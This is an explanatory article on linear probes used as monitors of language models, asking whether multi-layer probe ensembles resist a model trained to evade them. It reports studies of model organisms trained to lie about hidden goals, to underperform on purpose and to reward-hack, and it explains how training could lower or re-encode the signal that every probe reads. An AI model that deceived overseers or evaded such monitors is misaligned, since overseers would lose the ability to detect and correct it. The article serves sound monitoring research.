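# Can language models learn to evade linear probes spread across many layers?

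## What is a linear probe, and why place probes at many layers?

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a neural network as it runs and scores them for some property, such as whether a language model is lying or a request is harmful. Researchers first used probes to study image classifiers, and AI companies now use them as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs on Gemini to catch misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a similar safeguard for Anthropic's Claude.

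Training a model to get low probe scores could remove the bad behaviour, but it could also leave the behaviour unchanged and alter only the internal values that the probe reads. One proposed defence is a multi-layer ensemble, which combines the scores of probes at different depths of the model into one verdict. Whether the extra probes help depends on how information travels through the model.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

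A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. If h(l) is a token's vector on entry to layer l, then

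h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

where f is that layer's own computation. (The formula leaves out one thing: f also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens.) The running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. A 500-token response from an 80-layer model therefore produces 40,000 activations, each with thousands of entries.

The activation at any layer is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. The layers communicate by reading from it and writing to it, and it does no processing itself. Whatever a layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of real models do this, perhaps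 to free up room.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe assigns each activation a score:

score = w·h + b

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. Suppose activations had three entries instead of thousands, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. The activation (2, 0, 2) would score 4 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 4.

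To find w and b, researchers collect examples with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, run the model on them and save the activations. They then fit the probe, usually by logistic regression, without changing the language model. Logistic regression converts each score s into a probability of deception, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and assigns a penalty of −log p to a deceptive example and −log(1 − p) to an honest one. Each training step changes w in proportion to (y − p)h and b in proportion to y − p, where y is 1 for a deceptive example and 0 for an honest one. In the toy probe, the activation (1, 1, 0) scores 0, so p is 0.5. If it came from a deceptive answer, a step of size one would add half the activation to w and 0.5 to b. The weights would become (2.5, −0.5, 0.5) and the constant −0.5, so the same activation would score 1.5 and p would rise to 0.82. In practice, each step uses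 the whole dataset, and training continues until the total penalty stops falling.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. They noted that fitting a probe is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error rate fell almost continuously with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth.

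That result is possible because information becomes easier for a linear classifier to read with depth, even though a later layer cannot contain more information about the input image than the layer that feeds it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that low probe accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. So if a probe stops firing after training, the information may still be there in another form.

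### From token scores to an alarm

A probe produces one score per token, but a monitor usually needs one per response, so the token scores have to be combined. Take a response of three tokens with activations (0, 1, 2), (2, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0), which the toy probe scores −1, 4 and 0. Taking the mean gives the response a score of 1, and taking the maximum gives it 4. An attention probe learns a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts. If it gave the three tokens shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the response would score 3.1.

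The best rule for combining token scores depends on the task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried six rules on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. Attention, the mean and a softmax rule (an average that favours high-scoring tokens) did best, while using only the last token did consistently badly. They think this is probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. Kramár and colleagues, working with much longer inputs, found that attention probes raised too many false alarms. They got better results by taking the highest token score, which also keeps a short harmful passage from being averaged out over a long input.

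The monitor raises an alarm when the response's score passes a threshold. Imagine testing the toy probe on 100 harmless responses and 10 deceptive ones, with these results:

| Response score | Harmless responses | Deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 90 | 0 |

With the threshold at 1, the probe catches nine of the ten deceptive responses (90% recall) and wrongly flags ten of the 100 harmless ones (a 10% false positive rate). Raising the threshold to 2.8 leaves only one false positive, but the probe then catches only four deceptive responses, so its recall at a 1% false positive rate is 40%.

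AUROC summarises performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The table's 10 deceptive and 100 harmless responses form 1,000 pairs. Each of the four deceptive responses that score 3 outscores 99 harmless ones, and each of the other six outscores 90. The deceptive response therefore scores higher in 936 of the 1,000 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.936.

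The toy probe has an AUROC of 0.936, but with its threshold at 2.8 it catches only 40% of deceptive responses, at a false positive rate of 1%. Real probes show the same gap. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% false positives. For a monitor that watches ordinary traffic, recall at a low false positive rate is more useful than AUROC. If one in a thousand responses is deceptive, then among a million responses the toy probe would catch 400 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and raise 9,990 false alarms.

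### Why read activations as well as outputs?

One reason to place probes at many layers is that they add almost no computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that running a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with four billion parameters, small by current standards, takes about eight billion operations.

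The deeper reason to read activations is that the text sometimes does not contain the answer. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took two models that researchers had deliberately trained to pursue hidden goals and asked both about the same goal. Both denied having it, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and no reader could have told the lie from the truth. A probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. This probe was a small transformer that read many layers and tokens, so the result shows that the information was in the activations, but not whether a linear probe at one layer would have found it.

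Such cases are special, though. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that in the usual setting, where the model writes out its answer, a simple baseline with ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on the model's internals, so a high probe score alone is weak evidence that the probe has found anything the text does not show.

Activations also appeal to people who train models, because training on outputs rewards answers that merely look good. But once a probe's score affects training, a fall in that score becomes ambiguous. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) contrasts a model that stops lying with one that keeps lying undetected. The detector raises fewer alarms in both cases, but only the second is evasion, where the behaviour persists while the probe's score falls. *Obfuscated Activations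 Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) defines a related term, obfuscated activations, as those that get a low score from a monitor although the thing it should detect is clearly present. That definition concerns inputs crafted by an attacker, but it fits equally well when training has changed the model. In both settings, a probe's score cannot establish evasion by itself, so researchers have to measure the behaviour separately.

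### Two expectations about many layers

Suppose the only probe is at layer 20, and training removes the signal of deception from that layer. If the model still needs that signal to lie, later layers have to get it from somewhere, and a probe at layer 30 or 50 might detect it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found a similar dependence, in which earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them from there. Designers of monitors already use multiple layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers between 30% and 90% of a model's depth, and Cunningham and colleagues feed all layers into a single probe.

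The separate-obstacles expectation is that each added layer makes evasion harder, because each carries the signal partly in its own way. The model has to hide the signal at every probed layer while keeping its computation working. If training has weakened six probes until each misses half of the deceptive responses, and their misses are independent, only one deceptive response in 64 gets past all six. As the number of probed layers grows, the model should therefore need more training, or have to give up more capability or behaviour, to push recall down to a given level. This expectation has some basis in how models represent features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), earlier work found features whose directions drift from one layer to the next, so a change that evades one probe may not evade another.

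The shared-signal expectation is that the probes all detect much the same signal, which training can lower or re-encode at every layer at once. The six probes would then miss the same half of the responses, and five of them would add nothing. This is plausible because the residual stream is additive. Suppose one early layer writes the signal, and probes at six later layers all use the same direction w. If training reduces that write by three units along w, and the other layers do not compensate, all six scores fall by three. The same would happen to any additional probes that used w at later layers.

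*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) treats redundancy between adjacent layers as the normal expectation. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) measured the cosine similarity of neighbouring layers' activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and found values above 0.95 in some later parts of the models. But even at a similarity of 0.95, a component with nearly a third of the vector's length points in a new direction, and a signal of deception could easily fit inside it. These measurements also compare only neighbouring layers, so they are weak evidence about an ensemble whose probes sit ten layers apart.

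A model can re-encode information without losing any of it. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. In the toy example, let the rotation shift every activation's entries one place to the left. The activation (2, 0, 2) becomes (0, 2, 2), and the old probe's score drops from 4 to −2. A probe with its weights shifted the same way, to (−1, 0.5, 2), scores 4 again. The information is just as easy to read, but every probe that kept its old weights, at every layer, now points in the wrong direction. This proves that such a model exists, but not that ordinary training, which moves weights in small steps, would reach it.

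## How well do probes work before any model is trained against them?

To tell whether a model has learned to evade a probe, researchers need to know how much the probe caught before training. A probe might catch only 40% of a model's lies even when the model has not learned to evade it, and researchers who measured it only after training could mistake the misses for learned evasion. Several groups published such baselines in 2026, and their conclusions seem to conflict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that probes did badly on models trained to lie. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reported probes that outperformed monitors reading the text, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported probes that caught cheating which text monitors missed.

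### Instructed lies and trained lies

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the Security Institute, counts a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false when making it. That is hard to check. Researchers often test lie detectors on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show some behaviour. But a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the answer as a reflex. The study surveyed seven families of published organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Part of the problem is that many organisms start from Llama-3.3-70B, which reports on itself unreliably. When asked about four hidden behaviours it had not been trained to have, it falsely confessed on 17.5–20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

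They therefore built 13 organisms, covering seven hidden behaviours, from two Qwen models of 27 billion parameters. One organism treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. For each behaviour, they wrote a prompt describing it, collected the model's responses under that prompt, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and trained the model on the corrected responses without the prompt. The organisms learned to mention the secret in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and to deny it in the answer.

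To check that the models had learned more than this script, the researchers set tasks that needed the belief only indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of these tasks on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions.

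For comparison, Cooney and colleagues also collected lies that models were instructed to tell. They combined trivia questions with 64 prompts that push a model to lie and 64 that encourage honesty, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They ran this test on 31 open-weight models ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

The researchers tested four detectors on both kinds of lie. The Apollo probe, a 2025 method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, is trained on factual statements that follow an honest or a deceptive instruction, and its scores are averaged over the tokens of an answer. The Did-You-Lie probe, a new design, reads the token where the model answers yes or no when asked whether it has just lied. Each probe reads a single layer. A search picked the layer and the type of classifier, so some of these probes may be small neural networks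 instead of linear ones. The Unrelated Questions classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 irrelevant follow-up questions, and doesn't read any layer. The last detector is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the chain of thought and the answer as text.

When models were instructed to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. On the trained model organisms, the three detectors that do not read the chain of thought scored much lower. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

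| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 flags lies only four percentage points more often than honest answers. That is close to useless, yet the Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 is well above guessing. The threshold can explain the gap. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, then applied it to quite different conversations. If a new kind of conversation lowered all the toy probe's scores by 0.5, the four deceptive responses it caught with its threshold at 2.8 would score 2.5. The probe would then catch none of them, but its AUROC would stay the same.

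Small choices about the threshold can change a probe's measured recall. When Cooney and colleagues repeated Goldowsky-Dill's experiment, they found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered recall from 96% to 73.2%.

The chain-of-thought judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms, partly because of how the researchers selected the test cases. They had trained the organisms to state the secret in their reasoning, and they discarded any response whose reasoning gave no clear sign of it. Almost by construction, the remaining lies were ones that a reader of the reasoning could recognise. The judge would probably have missed the discarded lies. On Llama-3.3-70B, which does not write out its reasoning in this way, the same judge scored 0.53 even on instructed lies. The selection of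 test cases does not explain why the probes did badly.

### More training data and six layers

FAR.AI tried larger probes and much more data. The FIBS dataset of Hollinsworth and colleagues contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, and half end in a falsehood. Most can be labeled from the transcript alone. For example, a user might ask, "Did you answer accurately?", and whether "Yes" is true depends on the assistant's earlier answer. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

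All of the probes read six layers. The LinearEnsemble, the simplest example of a multi-layer ensemble, fits one linear probe per layer at the last token and averages the six results. The MLPEnsemble does the same with small neural networks. The EFC and axial probes combine the layers before scoring and read every token of the final exchange. EFC uses the average activation and how activation entries vary together across tokens, while the axial probe is a small transformer.

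The main test used AI agents doing computer tasks from two test suites, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs the agent also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They scored the activations once with "No" as the answer and once with "Yes", and took the difference, which removes any part of the score that comes from the conversation's subject rather than the answer.

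The strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The best text monitors, which saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a strict threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps, where EFC caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps taken by Qwen3.5-397B than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large open model, did. The LinearEnsemble did about as well as the larger probes on most big models, but when Kimi K3 was the agent, it reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.98 for EFC and the axial probe.

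These agents were following instructions, so the result is more consistent with the Security Institute's than it first appears. Both teams found that probes work well when a prompt produces the deception. The comparison with text monitors is also a little uneven, because the monitors had no access to the agent's system prompt, while the probes used activations from a model that had received the side task.

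The false positive rate could be higher in a new setting, because the researchers set the threshold on the same harmless steps they tested on. The rate is also per step, so if false alarms were independent, an honest run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one. False alarms probably cluster in particular runs, which would lower that chance, but Hollinsworth and colleagues say that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

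FIBS is also limited because it consists mostly of artificial conversations, and only 5.5% of its transcripts contain reasoning. FAR.AI's next dataset, *SynthDeception* (2026), is also synthetic but uses realistic agent scenarios from several domains. FAR.AI uses it to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes on models of different sizes.

### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) is about reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating, for example by reproducing a remembered solution when told to solve the problem itself. Goodfire found it in 50–96% of runs across three large open models and three agent benchmarks.

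The signal Goodfire found is a direction in activation space. Goodfire computed it from simple synthetic code examples using difference in means, which averages the activations for each of two classes of example and subtracts one average from the other. If the averages were (3, 1, 2) for cheating and (1, 2, 2) for honest work, the direction would be (2, −1, 0), and a linear probe could use it as its weight vector w. To see what the direction represented, Goodfire looked for internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another described a machine learning system that cheated by hiding information in an image. According to Goodfire, its probes catch hacks that chain-of-thought monitors miss and generalise well beyond their training data.

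That is encouraging, but reward hacking is in some ways easier to detect than lying. The record of a run often shows whether the model cheated, so researchers have less need to establish what it believed. Cheating was also very common in these runs. If half of all runs contain cheating, a probe with 50% recall at 1% false positives raises about 50 correct alarms for every false one. In the toy example, where only one response in a thousand was deceptive, most of the probe's alarms were false.

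### Does the model believe the opposite of what it says?

The most direct comparison between the two lie-detection studies uses the organisms both teams tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven of the Security Institute's organisms and trained an eighth, which steers business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. They kept only lies whose chain of thought revealed the goal, then removed that reasoning before running the axial probe on the activations.

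| Organism's hidden goal or belief | AUROC | Recall at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% |
| Protecting animals | 0.94 | 50% |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 37% |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 17% |
| User is male | 0.83 | 25% |
| User is female | 0.81 | 48% |
| Failing maths questions in English | 0.63 | 5% |

The AUROCs are mostly high, but on the Security Institute's seven organisms the probe caught at most half of the lies. So the studies differ less in usable detection than in their headline figures. The more complex probe, the LinearEnsemble, did no better here than the axial probe, with a median AUROC of 0.90 against 0.91. The researchers also tried a baseline with no probe, which asks the model directly whether it lied and compares how likely it is to admit or deny it. This baseline also had a median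 of 0.91.

In a comparison closer to the Security Institute's set-up, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.75. The axial probe was tested on these lies with the revealing chain of thought still in the context, which may have helped. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS scored 0.74–0.86, depending on the layer, so the best of them beat the Did-You-Lie probe by 0.11. Better training data may explain that part of the gap, but the two teams also used different questions and probed different tokens. The remaining 0.08 comes from the axial probe's design, which adds layers, tokens and capacity together.

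Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be right to give the maths organism's denials low scores, because the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when a conversation contains no maths. As evidence, they report that the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when they put a maths question and the organism's own answer earlier in the conversation. They also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It too did worst on this organism, detecting only 6% of its lies at a 2% false positive rate.

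But the added example also shows the model evidence of its own behaviour, which could make the lie easier to detect even if the belief was there all along. The test also included only lies where the chain of thought had mentioned the goal. If researchers treat a missed lie as proof that the model had no contrary belief, no result could count against the probe. Cooney and colleagues describe the same circularity in how test sets are built. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so test sets contain only lies that some method can detect.

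The Bird Labs organism gives a clearer case of belief changing with context. The model pursues its goal when the prompt says the user is a business customer, and the probe flags 94% of its denials. When the prompt says the user is on the free tier, the model behaves like the original one, and the probe flags only 2% of the same denials. The low figure is probably correct, since the model pursues no hidden goal in that setting. However, a probe run in one context may miss a goal that appears only in another.

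### Missed cases from distribution shift

Probes also miss cases when the data they monitor differ from the data they learned from. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) measured this with a linear probe at the middle layer in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, which uses lie detectors to decide which training examples need careful review. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, a probe trained on the same task it monitored flagged 0.3% of honest Llama responses and 1.9% of honest Qwen responses. Probes trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. They would have missed more lies if the threshold had been set to keep false positives at the original level.

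Probe performance also depended on the source of the text. In one test, a probe trained on text from other models flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's truthful responses.

A detector can do even worse on a new type of lie. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a probe with Goldowsky-Dill's default prompts on MASK, a benchmark where models contradict facts they know. Its AUROC was 0.374, so it usually scored the honest answer higher than the lie.

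Evidence is mixed on whether more varied training data helps. On SHADE-Arena, the FIBS probes were still improving when the training set reached 153,000 transcripts. But when Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on more varied data from Natarajan's team, its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models, instead of probes, to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but stayed at 0.70–0.75 on new types, and combining datasets did not help. The team suspects that the detectors learned surface features of each setting. Some of the labels may also have been wrong, because a model may hold different beliefs while playing a role.

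A probe that averages several layers can still miss most false answers when its threshold was set on different data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their FIBS probes on politically sensitive questions, about which Chinese models often make false statements without being told to lie. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But with a threshold carried over from FIBS, the LinearEnsemble caught only 17% of Kimi K3's false answers, while EFC and the axial probe caught all of them. None of the three flagged an honest answer.

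Fine-tuning can also cause a shift, even when nobody is trying to defeat a probe. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a prompt instead of training it in. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50, so it failed on this kind of lie whether the lie was prompted or trained in. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so the researchers attribute its poor results on the trained versions to fine-tuning. An outdated probe can't explain those results, because they had fitted a new one for each organism. A model trained against a probe could become harder to read for the same reason. This would look like evasion unless researchers also measured a second model that had the same fine-tuning without the probe.

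## How much accuracy does combining layers add?

The LinearEnsemble, which averages six layers, missed most of Kimi K3's false answers, but on many other tests it performed about as well as far larger probes. Even when a model hasn't been trained to evade probes, the value of extra layers depends on how a monitor combines their scores and how often probes at different layers make the same mistakes.

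### Four ways to combine layers

Suppose probes at layers 20, 40 and 60 score a response 4, 1 and −0.5, and each has a threshold of 2.8. A monitor could average the scores, which gives 1.5, or take the highest, which is 4. It could also raise an alarm if any probe's score exceeds that probe's threshold, as the layer-20 score does here. This is equivalent to subtracting each probe's threshold from its score and checking whether the highest result is above zero.

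Probes at different layers can produce scores on different scales, so averaging the raw scores can let one layer dominate. In the LinearEnsemble, Hollinsworth and colleagues divide each layer's activations by their typical length and convert each score to a probability before averaging. The three scores above would become 0.98, 0.73 and 0.38, with a mean of 0.70. Their rule also excludes any layer whose probe has barely learned anything, but it excluded none of the six.

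The remaining option is concatenation, which joins the activations end to end and fits one linear classifier to the result. If each activation had three entries, three layers would give a vector of nine entries, and the classifier would need nine weights. Cunningham and colleagues do this with every layer of Claude. The score is still a sum of one linear score per layer:

score = w20·h20 + w40·h40 + w60·h60 + b

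Training sets all the weights together, so a layer that would be a poor detector alone can still get large weights if it improves the combined score.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor uses the any-probe rule with 16 probes, each with a 1% false positive rate. If their errors are independent, a harmless response passes all 16 with probability 0.99^16, or about 0.85, so the monitor wrongly flags about 15% of harmless responses. To lower the monitor's false positive rate to 1%, each probe's rate has to fall to about 0.06%. That requires a much higher threshold, so each probe catches fewer deceptive responses.

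If the 16 probes were identical, they would all wrongly flag the same responses, and the combined false positive rate would stay at 1%. Real probes fall somewhere between these cases. Instead of guessing where, developers can run the whole ensemble on harmless responses and choose thresholds that give the combined verdict the false positive rate they want.

### How much averaging helps

A simple model shows what averaging can achieve. Assume that each probe's scores on harmless responses follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that its scores on deceptive responses follow the same curve shifted up by m, and that any two probes' scores have correlation r within each group.

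Averaging L probes leaves the gap between the groups at m but narrows the spread. The variance of the average has L terms for the individual probes, each equal to 1, and L(L − 1) terms for pairs of probes, each equal to r, all divided by L²:

variance = (L + L(L − 1)r) / L² = r + (1 − r)/L

Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the separation of the averaged score:

separation = m / √(r + (1 − r)/L)

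Adding probes shrinks the term (1 − r)/L, which comes from errors particular to each probe, but does not change the term r, which comes from errors the probes share.

If each probe has a separation of m = 2, a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false positive rate, and 37% of deceptive responses score above it. Averaging 16 independent probes raises the separation to 8 and recall to nearly 100%. But if the correlation between probes is r = 0.8, averaging them raises the separation to only 2.22 and recall to only 46%. The table gives recall at 1% false positives for other cases.

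| Probes averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 69% | 60% | 49% | 41% |
| 6 | 99% | 87% | 61% | 45% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 95% | 66% | 46% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 98% | 69% | 46% |

If the probes are correlated at r = 0.8, 16 of them are equivalent to about 1.2 independent probes, and six already give almost all the benefit. Combining 16 probes would raise AUROC only from 0.92 for a single probe to 0.94.

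The correlation r in this formula is easy to measure wrongly. Two good probes both score deceptive responses higher than harmless ones, so their scores correlate across a mixed dataset even if their errors are independent. With m = 2 and equal numbers of each kind of response, that overall correlation would be 0.5. To estimate r, researchers must compute the correlation separately for harmless and deceptive responses. The bell curve is also an approximation, and a threshold at 1% false positives depends on the far end of the curve, where real scores may fit it worst.

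### When another rule beats the average

Averaging works well when all the probes detect the signal about equally well. With 16 independent probes, m = 2 and a total false positive rate of 1%, averaging would catch nearly 100% of deceptive responses, compared with about 85% for the any-probe rule.

The order reverses when only one layer carries the signal. Suppose one probe has a separation of 4 and the other 15 respond only to noise. Averaging divides the gap by 16 but the standard deviation only by 4, which leaves a separation of 1 and a recall of 9%, compared with 78% for the any-probe rule. A developer who doesn't know which layer will reveal a new kind of deception therefore has some reason to prefer the any-probe rule, despite the false alarms.

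Unlike the other rules, concatenation can subtract one layer from another. For example, the layer-20 probe might have a separation of 2 and the layer-30 probe none, with their scores correlated at 0.8 because both react to the subject of the conversation. Averaging them would lower recall from 37% to 10%. Subtracting 0.8 times the layer-30 score from the layer-20 score removes the error they share, which leaves the gap at 2 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.6, so recall rises to 84%.

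The subtraction works only while the two layers' errors stay correlated. If the errors were uncorrelated on a new kind of conversation, the same threshold would flag about 14% of harmless responses instead of 1%. A jointly fitted classifier could therefore be very accurate on familiar data and still be a bad choice for varied traffic.

### Why probes at different layers share errors

Probes at different layers can make the same errors, partly because each layer adds its output to a shared residual stream. Suppose a harmless story about a liar pushes the activation at layer 20 along the probe's direction. Unless later layers cancel that push, it is still present at layer 30. If scores on harmless text have a variance of 1 at layer 20, and the layers in between add independent variation with a variance of 0.25 along the same direction, then scores at the two layers have a correlation of 1/√1.25,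 or 0.89. The correlation should be lower for probes that are further apart or have different directions.

Probes at different layers can also share errors because developers usually fit them to the same transcripts and labels. A wrong label affects every probe, and a shortcut that works at one layer probably works at neighbouring layers. Cunningham and colleagues labelled their probe's training data with scores from another classifier, so that classifier's mistakes could affect the probe at every layer, although labels from their original data pipeline gave similar performance.

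Choices about the training data can matter more than the choice of layer. Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than layer selection did. Picking the best probe for each type of deception after the fact raised AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe across all types. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit, because a working monitor can't choose its probe after seeing the results. Still, it suggests that probes trained on different kinds of deception may complement one another better than probes trained on the same data at different layers.

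Some evidence suggests that probes on distant layers miss different inputs. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues tested a probe at every layer on harmful prompts and on 16 kinds of rewording. Neighbouring layers had very similar patterns of detection rates across the different kinds, while some distant layers differed a lot. In Qwen3-4B, probes on the early layers readily detected one kind of rewording that probes on the last layers largely missed.

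These profiles do not give a value for r, because they compare detection rates for whole categories of prompts. Two layers could detect the same share of a category but miss different prompts, or have different detection rates but share most of their errors.

### Measured gains

Few published results isolate the effect of adding layers through a direct comparison. Four detectors illustrate this and the range of designs.

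| Detector | Layers it reads | Comparison with fewer layers | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble, Hollinsworth and colleagues | Six, from 30% to 90% of depth | Only on hidden-goal lies | 43,014 parameters on Kimi K3 |
| Claude probe, Cunningham and colleagues | All | Fewer layers did worse | About 377,000 operations per token for a 27-billion-parameter model |
| Sentinel, Liu and colleagues | Five to eight | None on the benchmarks | Under 5 million parameters, about 50 milliseconds per prompt |
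| Gemini probe, Kramár and colleagues | One, near the middle | Not applicable | Less than 1/10,000 of a language-model monitor |

A fair test compares an ensemble with a probe on the best single layer, which developers should choose using separate data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that the best layer for a truthfulness probe was 64–80% of the way through every Qwen2.5 model tested. With 100,000 labels, using the best layer instead of the last lowered the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085. An ensemble compared only with a last-layer probe could show a gain of that size just because it included a better layer.

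Cunningham and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for using many layers. They trained linear probes on different numbers of layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract dangerous information. They set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe that used all layers, and more succeeded against every probe that used fewer.

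This result supports concatenating layers, but it doesn't show that averaging separate probes would help as much, since a jointly fitted probe can subtract layers as well as add them. The attacks were also a fixed collection, so the result only measures detection of known attacks and doesn't test whether someone could adapt to the probe.

The FAR.AI results allow a rough comparison between averaging layers and reading them jointly. Among the larger models on SHADE-Arena, the LinearEnsemble scored clearly below the two joint probes, EFC and axial, only on Kimi K3. The MLPEnsemble, which reads the same layers at the same token as the LinearEnsemble, reached an AUROC of 0.94 there, so replacing the linear probes with small neural networks closed about half of the gap. Better training settings might have narrowed the rest, because the MLPEnsemble's settings were well short of the best ones for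 Kimi K3.

The joint probes also use more tokens than the ensembles, which confounds the comparison on BashArena too. Across three wordings of the follow-up question, the joint probes scored 0.97–0.99 on Kimi K3, while the ensembles scored 0.73–0.85. Combining layers within one probe and using extra tokens may each explain part of this large difference. More complex designs did not always perform better. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, another large open model, the LinearEnsemble detected more harmful SHADE-Arena steps at 1% false positives than any other detector.

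To avoid redundant layers when building Sentinel, Liu and colleagues ranked layers by AUROC and went down the list, keeping a layer only if its profile differed enough from those already chosen. For Llama-3.1-8B, this left layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. They then trained a small neural network on the concatenated activations from these layers, so Sentinel is not a linear probe.

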